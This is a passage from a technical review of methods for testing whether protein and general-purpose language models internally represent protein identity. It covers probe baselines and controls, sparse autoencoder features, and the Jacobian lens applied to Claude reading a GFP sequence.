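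Such baselines can perform as well as a protein model's activations as long as the proteins are familiar. *Modeling PROTAC Degradation Activity with Machine Learning* (2024) studies models that predict whether a drug will make a cell destroy a given protein. To test whether the activations representing each protein served only as "barcodes", the researchers replaced them with counts of amino acids. Accuracy on the validation data hardly changed, which on its own would have suggested that the activations contributed nothing, but accuracy on the test data fell by 6 points. On proteins absent from the training data, accuracy reached at most 57.9%.

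A classifier can also perform better because it receives more values per protein. *Leveraging Protein Language Model Embeddings for Catalytic Turnover Prediction of Adenylate Kinase* (2025) controls for this by giving each amino acid a random vector of 768 numbers, the same length as the activations of the protein model Ankh. Ankh's activations gave better predictions than the random vectors on every measure of how fast versions of one enzyme work, so their advantage did not come from the number of values alone.

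Position is another possible shortcut, because many proteins begin with similar signals that direct them to a part of the cell. *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (2026) includes separate baselines for short motifs and for position in the chain. An identity probe that averages over the whole string depends less on position than one that reads a single token.

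### Comparing the probe with the baseline

The model did not name 700 of the proteins in the invented study, and the probe identified the family of 350 of these. Suppose a fragment classifier identifies the family of 280. The probe appears to be better, but the researcher needs to see which proteins the two disagree on to know how sure to be of that.

| | Fragment classifier right | Fragment classifier wrong | Total |
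|---|---|---|---|
| Probe right | 230 | 120 | 350 |
| Probe wrong | 50 | 300 | 350 |
| Total | 280 | 420 | 700 |

McNemar's test uses only the 170 proteins on which exactly one of the two was right. If the probe and the fragment classifier were equally good, these should divide about evenly, with 85 for each. With b = 120 and c = 50, the statistic is

    (b − c)² / (b + c) = 70² / 170 ≈ 28.8

If two classifiers were equally good, the value would exceed 3.84 about 5% of the time and reach 28.8 less than once in ten million times.

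That calculation assumes the proteins are independent. If they came in groups of ten close relatives that always succeeded or failed together, the 120 and 50 would be only 12 and 5 independent cases. The statistic would then be 2.9, which is too low to rule out chance. Keeping only one protein from each group of relatives in the test set avoids the problem.

If the difference remains, it supports the claim that a linear classifier can extract the family more easily from these activations than from counts of three-letter fragments. The advantage is 70 proteins, or 10 percentage points, much smaller than the 45 points by which the probe beats chance. This does not show that the model recognised 350 proteins, or even the 120 that only the probe got right, because a classifier using longer fragments, or fragments with gaps, might identify many of those 120. The comparison also needs repeating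 on the 500 proteins that the model still missed when it could choose from the same 20 families.

For the 50 proteins that only the fragment classifier got right, the letters contain enough evidence to identify the family, but either the averaged activations made that evidence harder to extract or the probe had too few examples to find it.

### Shuffled strings

Shuffled controls can also show whether a probe depends on the order of the letters. A researcher can train the probe on real proteins and test it on shuffled copies. If it still assigns the copies to the original families, it is relying on composition. The researcher can also train and test a new probe entirely on shuffled proteins, which shows how well a probe can identify families from composition alone.

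Training a new probe is the safer option, because a shuffled protein may produce activations unlike any in the original training set. A probe trained on real proteins could fail on it for that reason alone, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the probe had relied on the order of the letters. For general-purpose models, shuffling also changes how the string divides into tokens. The researcher should check that real and shuffled strings have about the same number of tokens, because a difference in length could also change the model's response.

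Shuffling a protein also destroys its short fragments, so a gap between real and shuffled proteins does not show that the model recognised anything. To test for longer patterns, the researcher can cut each protein into pieces of ten residues and shuffle the order of the pieces. This keeps most three-letter fragments intact, so a drop in the probe's accuracy would point to information spread over longer stretches.

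### An untrained copy of the model

An untrained copy of the model has the same design but random weights. It has learned nothing, but it still mixes the tokens of a string in complicated ways, and its activations still contain the sequence. If a probe does as well on the copy as on the original, the researcher cannot credit the result to what the model learned.

A probe can be accurate even on an untrained network. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) probed the text model ELMo for parts of speech, such as noun and verb. A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on ELMo's first layer, 96.6% on its second, and 96.3% on untrained layers placed on top of ELMo's word vectors. Most words are nearly always the same part of speech, so the probe could do well just by identifying the word. According to Hewitt and Liang, an earlier study by Zhang and Bowman found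 much the same, but the trained models did clearly better when the probes had fewer training examples. A protein study should likewise compare trained and untrained models using several sizes of training set for the probe.

Elnaggar and colleagues compared ProtT5 with an untrained copy. Even the untrained copy's averaged activations separated short proteins from long ones, although averaging gives every protein a vector of the same size. The trained model's activations separated proteins by structural class and by broad group of organisms much more clearly than the untrained copy's did.

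If a probe does better on a general-purpose model than on an untrained copy, that is still not quite enough to show that the model knows about proteins. Training on English could make letters and their combinations easier to extract from the activations, even if the model never saw a protein. A better comparison would be a similar model trained on text with the protein sequences removed, but no such model seems to exist. Researchers can at least create an untrained copy of any open model, such as Qwen3-8B, though outsiders cannot do this for Claude or Gemini.

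### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang wanted to measure how much a probe can memorise. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that if "dog" drew "verb", every "dog" in the training and test data counted as a verb. They called this a control task. Since the activations have no reason to reflect the random labels, Hewitt and Liang reasoned that the probe must learn the labels itself. They defined

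    selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on random labels

| Activations | Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, first layer | Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, first layer | One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | Linear | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Untrained layers | Linear | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

The more complex probe gained 0.1 points on the real labels but memorised random ones far better, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Probes on ELMo's second layer and on the untrained layers were almost equally accurate on real labels, but the second-layer probe was more selective. It was worse at learning random labels, which suggests that it relied less on identifying individual words.

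The method does not carry over directly to proteins. It relies on the same words occurring in training and test sentences, so that a probe that has memorised the label for "dog" can use it again, but each protein occurs only once. If every protein were given a random family, no probe could predict the labels of new proteins, and all would score about 5%. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shows this effect. It shuffled labels across whole sequences, and on a task with two equally common answers, accuracy stayed between 49.8% and 50.2%. Shuffling labels this way is useful for catching mistakes such as test proteins leaking into the training set, but it does not measure how much a probe can memorise. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, raised the same difficulty for labels that apply to whole sentences.

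One control is to give each group of close homologues a random label and put members of every group in both the training and test sets. The probe's accuracy on these labels shows how well it could do just by recognising close relatives. The main experiment must avoid splitting groups this way, so the researcher also has to train and test the probe on the real labels with this split, for comparison.

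A control can also target a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* tests probes that could succeed by detecting how far along a chain of reasoning an activation came from. One of its controls shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position, which keeps the relationship between label and position but removes any other. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUC for one model and 0.263 for the other. The equivalent for proteins is to shuffle family labels among proteins of similar length and composition, so that a probe trained on the shuffled labels can learn only what length and composition predict.

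Researchers disagree about what selectivity shows. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property. Pimentel and colleagues object that selectivity penalises memorisation, which is a large part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random labels can come only from the probe. When it replaced a trained model with a random one, accuracy on the random labels dropped substantially under all three of its methods. So selectivity also depends on how easily the probe can use the activations to tell individual items apart.

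Pimentel and colleagues prefer to compare the activations with a deliberately reduced version of them, c(H):

    gain = I(Y; H) − I(Y; c(H))

In their tests, when c(H) kept only which word was present, the text model BERT had a positive gain for parts of speech in only five of eleven languages. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) finds that gain and selectivity are nearly equivalent if both use the same measure of error, so choosing between them matters less than choosing what to hold constant. For proteins, c(H) could be defined to keep only the fragment counts. The fragment classifier is a practical version of this comparison.

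### Which organism did the protein come from?

A probe can identify a protein's source organism without identifying the protein. In DNA, three consecutive chemical letters specify each amino acid. Species whose DNA is rich in the letters G and C tend to use more alanine, glycine, proline and arginine, while species with little G and C use more lysine, asparagine and isoleucine. This bias affects thousands of a species' proteins, so a classifier given only amino-acid proportions can often tell two species apart.

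*ProtTrans* contains an early report that a protein model's activations reflect which kind of organism the protein comes from. Elnaggar and colleagues averaged each protein's last-layer activations and plotted the averages with t-SNE, which places similar vectors close together on a flat map. They coloured each protein by whether it came from bacteria, archaea (another group of single-celled organisms), eukaryotes (which include animals and plants) or viruses. All their models separated these groups to some extent, and bacteria and eukaryotes formed clearer clusters than archaea and viruses.

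The evidence is visual, and Elnaggar and colleagues warn that people may see correct patterns even in the map from an untrained model. They also did not test whether composition could explain the clusters. The clusters could also arise because the groups contributed different kinds of protein to the collection. Viruses, for example, need outer-shell proteins that bacteria do not, so a model could separate the two by function.

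Comparing the same protein across species removes this last explanation. A researcher could choose five species and 100 proteins that all five have, train the probe on 80 of the proteins and test it on the other 20. Each protein appears once per species, so knowing which protein it is doesn't help identify the species, and guessing is right 20% of the time. Composition can still differ between the five versions, so the researcher should choose species with similar overall composition and run the composition classifier on the same proteins. If the probe clearly outperforms that classifier, the model's activations carry some other sign of the species. That sign could still be a general feature of the species' proteins, so the result would not show that the model recognises a particular protein as human or bacterial.

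### A probe that failed on new groups

*Probing Risk Representations in Protein Language Models* (Gupta, 2026) shows how much the choice of test set can change a conclusion. In this independent project, done at a hackathon with Apart Research, Gupta used linear probes on ESM-2's activations to try to separate proteins of officially listed dangerous organisms from those of harmless relatives. The 1,264 proteins came from nine families of organisms (groups of related species, not protein families like Pfam's).

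The probe had an AUC of 0.969 on a random tenth of the proteins from the families used for training, but 0.694 on three families that Gupta had withheld completely. A probe on a larger version of ESM-2 did worse on the withheld families, at 0.622. The probe had apparently learned features of particular groups of organisms. If Gupta had used only the random split, the project would have seemed to show that ESM-2 represents danger in general.

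Gupta also compared the probe with a BLAST search on the 171 withheld proteins. Only the probe was right on 35 of them and only BLAST on 50, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.128). BLAST could probably search database entries from the withheld groups, which the probe had never seen, so the comparison may have favoured BLAST. Even so, it gives no evidence that the activations offered an advantage.

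The probe flagged 17.7% of the harmless test proteins as dangerous, but 66.1% after Gupta scrambled the order of their letters. Scrambling doesn't change a protein's amino acid composition, so composition cannot explain the increase. The probe seems to have responded partly to how unusual a sequence was.

The negative result does not prove that ESM-2 lacks the relevant information. Gupta gave every protein the label of its organism, so a harmless protein from a listed organism counted as dangerous. No probe could learn a general concept of danger from these labels. The good scores within families may reflect an ability to tell organisms apart.

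Probes for function can use the same kind of test, because unrelated protein families sometimes do the same job. For example, enzymes that cut other proteins evolved several times independently. A researcher could train a probe to recognise these enzymes in some families, then test it on a family with a separate origin and on families that have other functions. The probe then couldn't identify the enzymes from shared letters or a close relative in its training data.

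## What do sparse autoencoders find when a model reads proteins?

A linear probe learns from labelled proteins, so part of its success may come from the labels. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns from a model's activations without labels. It breaks each activation into a few components, called features, and researchers then check whether any feature matches a property such as protein family or function. Most SAE studies of proteins use protein language models, especially ESM-2. These models cannot answer in words, so their features show what a network learns from sequences, but not whether a model that can answer in words represents a protein's identity without stating it.

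### Rebuilding an activation from a few features

The smallest ESM-2 model has 320 numbers, or neurons, at each position and layer, far fewer than the number of properties a protein can have. It seems to store each property as a combination of neurons, so each neuron helps represent several unrelated properties. Researchers call this superposition. It can work because only a few properties apply at each position.

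An SAE tries to undo the mixing. Its encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list of feature strengths z:

    z = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc)

ReLU replaces every negative number with 0, so a feature is either off or positive. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the features that are on:

    x̂ = b_dec + Σ_i z_i d_i

Each d_i is a list of numbers as long as x, and together these lists form the SAE's dictionary. Training adjusts the dictionary, the encoder weights W_enc and the constants b_enc and b_dec to make the following quantity small:

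    ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i z_i

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activation, and the second penalises active features. If λ is 0.5, turning on a feature at strength 0.1 adds 0.05 to the penalty. If doing so reduces the squared error by only 0.03, training favours leaving the feature off. Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, instead kept only the k strongest features at each position and minimised the error alone, which lets the researcher set the number of active features directly.

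Neither version uses labels, so if one of an SAE's features fires only on kinases, the activations already set kinases apart.

Labels can still influence an SAE's features through the model's training. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* applies an SAE to a version of ESM-2 already trained on measurements of heat stability, and notes that the features are not independent of that training. *ProtSAE* (2025) uses biological annotations to train the SAE itself, which may make the features easier to interpret but makes them weaker evidence of what the model represented on its own.

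### Matching features to known biology

An SAE's features have no names, unlike the output of the Jacobian lens, which also needs no family labels but produces words. Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, trained an SAE with 10,240 features on each of the six layers of the smallest ESM-2, then compared the features with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, such as binding sites and domains. They treated each feature as a detector and combined its precision P (the share of its hits that are correct) with its recall R (the share of true cases it hits):

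    F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

One feature fired at only two positions in tyrosine recombinases, a family of enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA. All its hits were correct, but the domain is hundreds of residues long, so the feature's recall was only 0.011 and its F1 about 0.02. Simon and Zou therefore counted a whole domain as found if the feature fired anywhere in it, which raised both recall and F1 to 1. This scoring suits the question of identity, because a feature needs to fire at only one position to identify the family. However, a feature can then have a high F1 without covering the whole domain.

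In the best layer, 2,548 features had an F1 above 0.5 with some concept, both on the proteins used to find the matches and on held-out ones. The features of a single layer matched up to 143 concepts. By comparison, the model's own neurons had at most 46 matches in a layer, covering 15 concepts.

Simon and Zou also trained SAEs on a copy of ESM-2 with shuffled weights. None of the resulting features matched a biological concept, but hundreds matched individual amino acids. An SAE can apparently recover amino acid identity from any network that preserves it, but finds features for domains and binding sites only if the network has learned from proteins.

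Fewer than 20% of the features across layers matched Swiss-Prot concepts. To describe more of them, Simon and Zou gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet examples of proteins on which a feature fired strongly, weakly or not at all, and had it describe the feature. They then used the descriptions, together with the Swiss-Prot records of other proteins, to predict how strongly each feature would fire on those proteins. The median correlation between predicted and actual strength was 0.72. Many of the unmatched features therefore seem to follow some pattern, even if the database has no entry for it.

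### Features for residues and features for families

Some features respond to one kind of residue, such as a cysteine that forms a bond with another cysteine. These features reveal little about which protein the model is reading. To find features that reveal more, Adams and colleagues trained SAEs on a 650-million-parameter version of ESM-2 and tested whether each feature could predict membership of a protein family. They called a feature family-specific if its F1 was above 0.7 at some activation threshold. They grouped the test proteins at 30% sequence identity to limit near-copies.

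One feature fires strongly on the central helix of beta-lactamases, enzymes that break down penicillin and similar antibiotics, but only weakly on similar helices in other families. It therefore identifies the family, even though it marks only a short stretch of the chain. Another feature fires on disordered regions, which have no fixed shape, in proteins from many families, so it does not identify any of them. The length of the stretch a feature marks is thus a poor guide to its meaning, which depends on which proteins it fires on weakly or not at all.

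A feature can also be less specific than its label. Simon and Zou found three features that matched the barrel-shaped part of TonB-dependent receptors, which carry nutrients into bacteria. One had an F1 of 0.998 and fired on almost nothing else. The others scored 0.793 and 0.611 because they also fired on barrels in other proteins. If one of those two fires, the model has probably represented a barrel, but it may not have recognised the receptor.

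The number of family-specific features depends partly on the SAE. Adams and colleagues found more of them when they allowed fewer active features per position and when they made the dictionary larger. So the number of such features can't be taken as the number of families the model represents.

A feature can score well on a small family by chance. If a family has only three members in the test set, a feature that fires on two of them and nothing else has an F1 of 0.8. With thousands of features and thousands of families, some such matches will occur, so each one needs checking on held-out proteins.

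### Recognising a site or recognising a protein

A feature that recognises a whole protein can look like a detector for one of its parts. Suppose a test set has 100 kinases and 900 other proteins, each with 300 residues, and 10 residues in every kinase bind ATP. A feature that fires on every kinase residue and no others fires on all 1,000 binding residues and about 10% of the rest (29,000 of 299,000), so its AUC as a detector of ATP binding is 0.95. If the comparison uses only the other kinase residues, the feature fires on all of them too, and its AUC drops to 0.5, which is chance.

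Hinjos and Urcelay (2026), in *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models*, used this stricter comparison for 110 Swiss-Prot concepts. They took the negative examples from the same proteins as the positive ones, so a unit could not score well just by recognising the protein. Their method, a generative latent prior, is a network that learns to turn random noise into realistic activations. Unlike an SAE, it does not assume that an activation is a sum of a few features. They tested whether single units in this network detect concepts better than other kinds of unit. For each concept, they chose the best unit on half of the proteins and scored it on the rest.

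| Best single unit | Mean AUC, ESM-2 with 8 million parameters | Mean AUC, ESM-2 with 650 million |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of the generative latent prior | 0.903 | 0.932 |
| SAE feature from *InterPLM* | 0.845 | 0.872 |
| Neuron inside ESM-2's feedforward layers | 0.877 | 0.850 |
| Single number in the activation | 0.833 | 0.872 |

SAE features did little or no better than single numbers in the activation (neurons), which seems to contradict Simon and Zou's result of 2,548 matches for SAE features against 46 for neurons. Much of the difference may come from measuring with AUC here and F1 there. Suppose a concept applies to 1% of residues, and a unit fires on 90% of those and on 10% of the rest. Its AUC is 0.9, but only about 8% of the residues it fires on have the concept, so its F1 is 0.15. A neuron that responds to several concepts could therefore have a high AUC and still fail Simon and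 Zou's threshold. Taking negatives from the same proteins may also have reduced the SAE features' advantage, if part of it came from recognising proteins.

The generative latent prior seems to have captured little that the SAE lacked. In the larger model, its best unit beat the best SAE feature on 105 of the 110 concepts, but a probe that combined 20 SAE features matched it on 101 of those. Hinjos and Urcelay conclude that the prior's units mostly concentrate information that the SAE spreads over several features. The SAE could spread information about a protein family in the same way. The model may therefore represent a family even if no single feature marks it, and a researcher should test small groups of features before concluding that it does not.

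Testing a feature for family identity requires negatives from other families, because all residues in a protein belong to the same family. The beta-lactamase feature needs a comparison with similar helices in other families. The test proteins also need the same controls for related proteins and composition as a probe.

### Labels written by a language model

*Sparse autoencoders uncover biologically interpretable features in protein language model representations* (Gujral, Bafna and colleagues, 2025) also used Claude to label features, by comparing them with what biologists know about each protein, such as its family, function and location in the cell. An SAE of this kind might expand a protein's representation from 480 numbers to 20,000, according to MIT News' *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models*. The features most often encoded protein family and certain functions,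 including several metabolic processes. Simon and Zou had posted their own SAE study of a protein language model eight months earlier, although MIT News calls the Gujral study the first.

Two groups working separately both found features for domains or families, which supports the finding. But when a language model writes a feature's label from protein records, the label describes the proteins on which the feature fires, and the feature may respond to something simpler that they share. MIT News describes a label for proteins that move ions or amino acids across the cell's outer membrane. A feature that responds only to the water-repelling stretches in membrane proteins could get the same label. One could check by testing the feature on membrane proteins that do not transport anything.

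Labelling every feature can also make researchers seem to understand more than they do. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) describes an SAE on ESMC, a protein language model with 6 billion parameters. GPT-5 annotated all 16,384 of the SAE's features, classing 3,096 as structural motifs, 2,984 as binding sites for other molecules and 2,254 as domains, but also 967 as biases in amino-acid composition.

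In *RumiFold*, Lu and colleagues trained a separate SAE of the same size on activations from this model, which they call ESM-C. They applied a stricter rule, labeling a feature only if it predicted a Swiss-Prot annotation on held-out proteins better than an untrained dictionary did. Only 21.3% of the features qualified. The true share is probably higher, because the rule treats a missing annotation as proof that the property is absent. Still, a written description of a feature is much easier to obtain than a label that predicts annotations.

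### Do different models learn the same features?

An SAE's features could reflect real regularities in proteins or the quirks of one model. Steenwyk's May 2026 preprint, *Structure tokens sharpen the feature vocabulary of protein language models*, compared features from ESM-2 with those from ESM-3, a larger model that can also take a protein's folded shape as input. The two models shared 78% of their features, against 14.2% with permuted data. The shared features were also much better at detecting functional sites (AUC 0.925) than features found in only one model (AUC 0.661).

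The models differ in design and training task, so this is good evidence that the shared features are not accidents of one network. The permuted baseline is easy to beat, though. Hinjos and Urcelay note that SAEs trained on the same activations from different random seeds can learn different dictionaries. A more informative baseline would be the overlap between two SAEs trained on the same model. If that overlap were also about 78%, ESM-2 and ESM-3 would agree as closely as the method can measure.

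A researcher could make a similar comparison with a general-purpose model by running the same proteins through ESM-2 and an open model such as Qwen3-8B, then looking for pairs of features, one from each model, that fire on the same proteins. If Qwen3-8B had features that matched ESM-2's family-specific ones, it would probably have learned some of the same families, whether or not it could name them. The comparison would have to leave out features for single amino acids, since even a network with shuffled weights has those.

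### Do SAE features beat plain probes?

SAE features offer little advantage over the original activations if the goal is only to predict a protein's label. Adams and colleagues trained linear probes on both to predict helices and strands, location in the cell, heat stability, and whether hamster cells can produce a human protein. The two sets of probes were about equally accurate in every layer they tried, except that SAE features did better on helices and strands in most layers. Adams and colleagues attribute this exception to the many features that correspond to such structures.

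Results on text are less encouraging. Adams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kantamneni and colleagues among studies in which probes on SAE features matched or beat plain probes. But in a larger comparison in 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues found that probes on SAE features did not consistently outperform good plain probes.

Relying on one SAE feature can be worse than training a classifier. *LAMBDA* tests methods for finding viral DNA that has inserted itself into bacterial genomes. One uses a single SAE feature from Evo 2, a DNA model, and another uses a classifier trained on Evo 2. The feature fired cleanly on the viral regions of some genomes but was noisy in others. Its average Matthews correlation coefficient was 0.636, compared with 0.680 for the classifier. A feature that looks convincing in a few well-chosen examples may therefore miss many cases.

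SAEs are still useful for studying latent identity because they let researchers inspect what a prediction relies on. A plain probe for beta-lactamases has thousands of weights that nobody can interpret directly. A probe on SAE features might put most of its weight on the feature for the central helix, or on one that responds to a common amino acid. The second result would suggest that the probe relies on amino acid composition, even if its accuracy were high.

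### Testing a model that can answer

Adams and colleagues note that researchers have also used SAEs to find interpretable features in general-purpose models, including GPT-4 and Claude. RumiFold, the adapted Qwen3-8B, is close to the case of interest here because it answers questions about proteins in words. Lu and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 features on the values that RumiFold stores for each residue and looks up when it answers. When they replaced the stored values with the SAEs' reconstructions, the score for its answers about function fell only slightly, from 0.781 to 0.774. The features therefore capture nearly everything these answers depend on.

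Under the same strict rule, 13.7% of RumiFold's features got a label, compared with 1.1% for an untrained dictionary. Most of the labelled features detect a family or domain and fire on a few residues of each member. About one in a hundred responds to a particular kind of residue, such as the histidines that bind ubiquinone.

These family features may not come from the language model, because RumiFold receives ESM-C's activations instead of letters, and most of the labelled features in those activations were already family detectors. RumiFold's training seems to have contributed more to features for individual sites. Of 69 kinds of active site, 7 had their own feature in ESM-C's activations, and 19 had one in RumiFold after its training on protein function. Lu and colleagues did not switch any feature on or off, so the labels describe what each feature responds to but not what it does.

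Testing whether a general-purpose model represents protein families it fails to name would require giving a model such as the original Qwen3-8B the amino-acid letters themselves. An SAE trained on ordinary text would probably have few features for amino-acid strings, so the researcher should train one on activations recorded over many proteins. The researcher would then use labelled proteins to pick features selective for one family, confirm them on other proteins, and fix the list before checking those features on sequences whose family the model names wrongly.

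Suppose there are 200 such sequences, and the SAE has one feature for the true family and another for the family in the model's answer. In this invented example, the features fire as follows.

| | Feature for the named family fires | It does not fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature for the true family fires | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| It does not fire | 50 | 60 | 110 |
| Total | 80 | 120 | 200 |

If these features fire on 2% of proteins from other families, about 4 of the 200 sequences would activate the true family's feature by chance, far fewer than the 90 that did. The 60 sequences that activate only that feature are the best candidates for latent identity, because the activations indicate the right family while the model names another. For the 50 that activate only the named family's feature, the model seems to have represented the wrong family from the start. When both features fire, their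 strengths are hard to compare directly because each has its own typical range, so it would be better to compare each with its usual strength on true members of its family.

An SAE feature can show that a model represented the right protein only if the feature distinguishes that protein from the one the model confused it with. A feature for aspartic proteases could not distinguish ASPRV1 from DDI2, because it would fire for both. An SAE may not have such a distinguishing feature for a protein that is rare in its training data.

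The same features should also be tested on proteins the model names correctly. If they fire on 95% of those but only 45% of the misnamed ones, the model probably gets many names wrong because it fails to recognise the family. If the two rates are about equal, it more likely recognises the family but fails to produce the name.

The 60 sequences that set off neither feature are hard to interpret. The model may not have recognised the family, or the SAE may have missed it through absorption, a known fault in which a narrow feature takes over from a broad one. For example, a kinase feature might stay off for one type of kinase because a feature for that type already covers it. A plain probe for the same families, trained on the same activations, could recover some of these cases. The feature may also fire only late in the string, so the researcher should record its activation at every position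 as well as the average.

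## What does the Jacobian lens show when Claude reads a protein sequence?

The Jacobian lens (J-lens), unlike a sparse autoencoder, describes an activation as a ranked list of words from the model's own vocabulary. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced the lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) and tried it on many kinds of prompt, including a raw protein sequence. At intermediate layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the list contained words for the protein's biological function. Nobody else seems to have published a readout of a protein's identity from a general-purpose model's activations over amino-acid letters.

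### One famous protein

The protein is one of six examples that Gurnee and colleagues chose to illustrate what the lens can find, along with a bug in some code and a face drawn with keyboard characters. They do not discuss whether Sonnet 4.5 could name the protein when asked. They also compare the J-lens with older methods on a fluorescent protein, and test a variant of the lens on avGFP, a green fluorescent protein (GFP) from jellyfish. The three protein examples probably use the same sequence.

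In the comparison, an older method that guesses the model's next token from its earlier layers returned the next letter of the sequence. Sonnet 4.5 was evidently still predicting more of the sequence, so the function words reflect something it represented while reading rather than the start of an answer.

The avGFP example used a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and took the reading at the token "ft". In GFP's full sequence, F is followed by T only once, at positions 8 and 9. If the prompt gave the usual sequence from its start, Haiku 4.5 had read only nine residues, MSKGEELFT. Nine residues are too few to reveal a fold, and the ones that produce the glow come much later, at positions 65 to 67. If the model could identify the protein by then, it almost certainly saw this opening in its training data.

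The reading from Sonnet 4.5 may come from a later position, but memory is the more likely explanation there too. In Tu's test, Claude models older than Opus 4.7 did barely better on real sequences than on shuffled ones. Opus 4.6, which is newer than Sonnet 4.5, named few families correctly when Mungall and Joachimiak tested it. The GFP readout may therefore be a poor guide to what Sonnet 4.5 represents when it reads an obscure protein.

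### From slopes to words

The logit lens is the simplest way to read an activation from an earlier layer. It applies the model's last step, which produces the output probabilities, directly to that activation. This often fails because earlier layers store information in a different form. The J-lens first translates the activation into the form the final layer uses.

To find the translation, a researcher works out what happens when one number in the activation at layer ℓ and position t changes very slightly. The final activations at position t and at later positions t' change slightly in response. The Jacobian is the table of all these effects, each expressed per unit of change. If each activation has 4,096 numbers, the table has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. Gurnee and colleagues computed such tables on 1,000 texts of 128 tokens, drawn from material similar to training data, and averaged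 them:

    J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t' / ∂h_ℓ,t over all texts, all t and all t' ≥ t

The effects on a single text depend partly on what the model is doing in that text. The average keeps the tendencies that hold across many contexts. For Sonnet 4.5, the researchers measured the effects at the second-to-last layer because including the last layer sometimes added noise.

To read an activation h_ℓ, the researcher multiplies it by the averaged table and applies the model's usual last step:

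    lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

W_U contains the output vectors u_v of all the tokens, and norm is the model's own rescaling of the activation before that step.

Consider an invented model with only two numbers per activation. The output vector for "fluorescent" is (1, 0) and the one for "kinase" is (0, 1). At some middle layer the activation is (1, 2), so the logit lens scores "fluorescent" 1 and "kinase" 2, and puts "kinase" first. Suppose the averaged table is

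    J_ℓ = | 0.5   2 |
          | 0     1 |

The translated activation is (0.5 × 1 + 2 × 2, 0 × 1 + 1 × 2) = (4.5, 2), and "fluorescent" now ranks first. In this model, the second number at the middle layer mainly raises the first number at the end, and the logit lens does not account for this effect.

A third method, the tuned lens, also uses a translation for each layer, but researchers train it to match the model's next-token predictions. The three methods gave very different results on the fluorescent protein.

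| Method | Source of the translation | Result on the fluorescent protein |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | None | Largely noise |
| Tuned lens | Training to predict the model's output | The next letter of the sequence |
| J-lens | Average effects on present and later activations | A coherent series of intermediate concepts |

With only the older methods, a researcher might have concluded that Sonnet 4.5 had nothing in mind but the next letter.

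The J-lens works only in some layers. Gurnee and colleagues scaled layer depth from 0 to 100 and found that the lens's output was mostly noise before about layer 38 and became predictions of the next token after about layer 92. They do not know whether the early layers hold nothing the model could put into words or the lens fails to read them.

### No protein labels

The J-lens uses 128,000 tokens of general text and, unlike a probe, no protein labels, so it cannot have learned the families itself. If it lists a correct function for a sequence, the connection between the activation and the word comes from the model's own weights. A researcher can also apply it to a protein that is the only example of its label.

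People can still introduce bias when they choose which readouts to show. A string of 100 tokens read at 25 layers gives 2,500 lists, and someone who already knows the protein will easily notice the lists that fit. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that some lists contain words they cannot interpret, and they have not measured how often this happens. They did measure how often the lens recovers a known intermediate concept on six kinds of prompt, including arithmetic, rhymes and misspelt words, but none involved proteins. The GFP example therefore does not show how often the method would work on other proteins.

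The example could also mislead because GFP is one of the proteins people write about most, so a model might represent "fluorescent" whenever it reads any amino-acid string. A shuffled copy of GFP would test this, but Gurnee and colleagues do not report trying one.

### Function, family or name?

Anthropic describes the result as a readout of the protein's biological function, and makes no claim about its exact name or source organism. For GFP, though, function and name are hard to separate, because "fluorescent" describes what the protein does and is also part of the names of the protein and its family. A model could have learned to associate the sequence with the name without representing anything about light.

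A related word is even weaker evidence. When Sonnet 4.5 had read only "shark" in a list of animals, the J-lens also showed "whale", "submarine" and "ocean". Likewise, if "jellyfish" appeared while a model read GFP, the model might just be associating jellyfish with fluorescence, and the same word might appear for a fluorescent protein from a coral. The J-lens output also doesn't show how the words relate. "Protein", "green" and "light" could describe a protein that emits green light or one that absorbs it.

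Protein names are a bigger problem, because the basic lens has one entry per token and most names take several. In one of Gurnee and colleagues' examples, "photosynthesis" appeared only as the fragment "phot". A name such as ASPRV1 would probably also appear as a short fragment, which might begin many unrelated words. On questions with an unstated intermediate concept, the lens recovered single-token concepts well but did much worse as the concepts took more tokens.

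They built two variants to get around this. The template lens starts from short passages that lead up to a given word without using it. For each word w, it averages the activations at the ends of these passages and compares the result μ_w with the average μ over all words:

    t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)

Σ describes how the activations usually vary, so the formula gives less weight to common differences. The term λI, where I is the identity matrix, keeps the calculation stable. The resulting vector t_w represents contexts in which the model is about to output w. The success rate of t_w was roughly the same for words of one to four tokens.

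A researcher could make a template for ASPRV1 from English descriptions of the protein. The template would contain no information about the protein's sequence, so a match with the activations over the sequence would still have to come from the model. But the templates for ASPRV1 and DDI2, like the vectors for their names, might be nearly identical unless the descriptions focused on what distinguishes the proteins.

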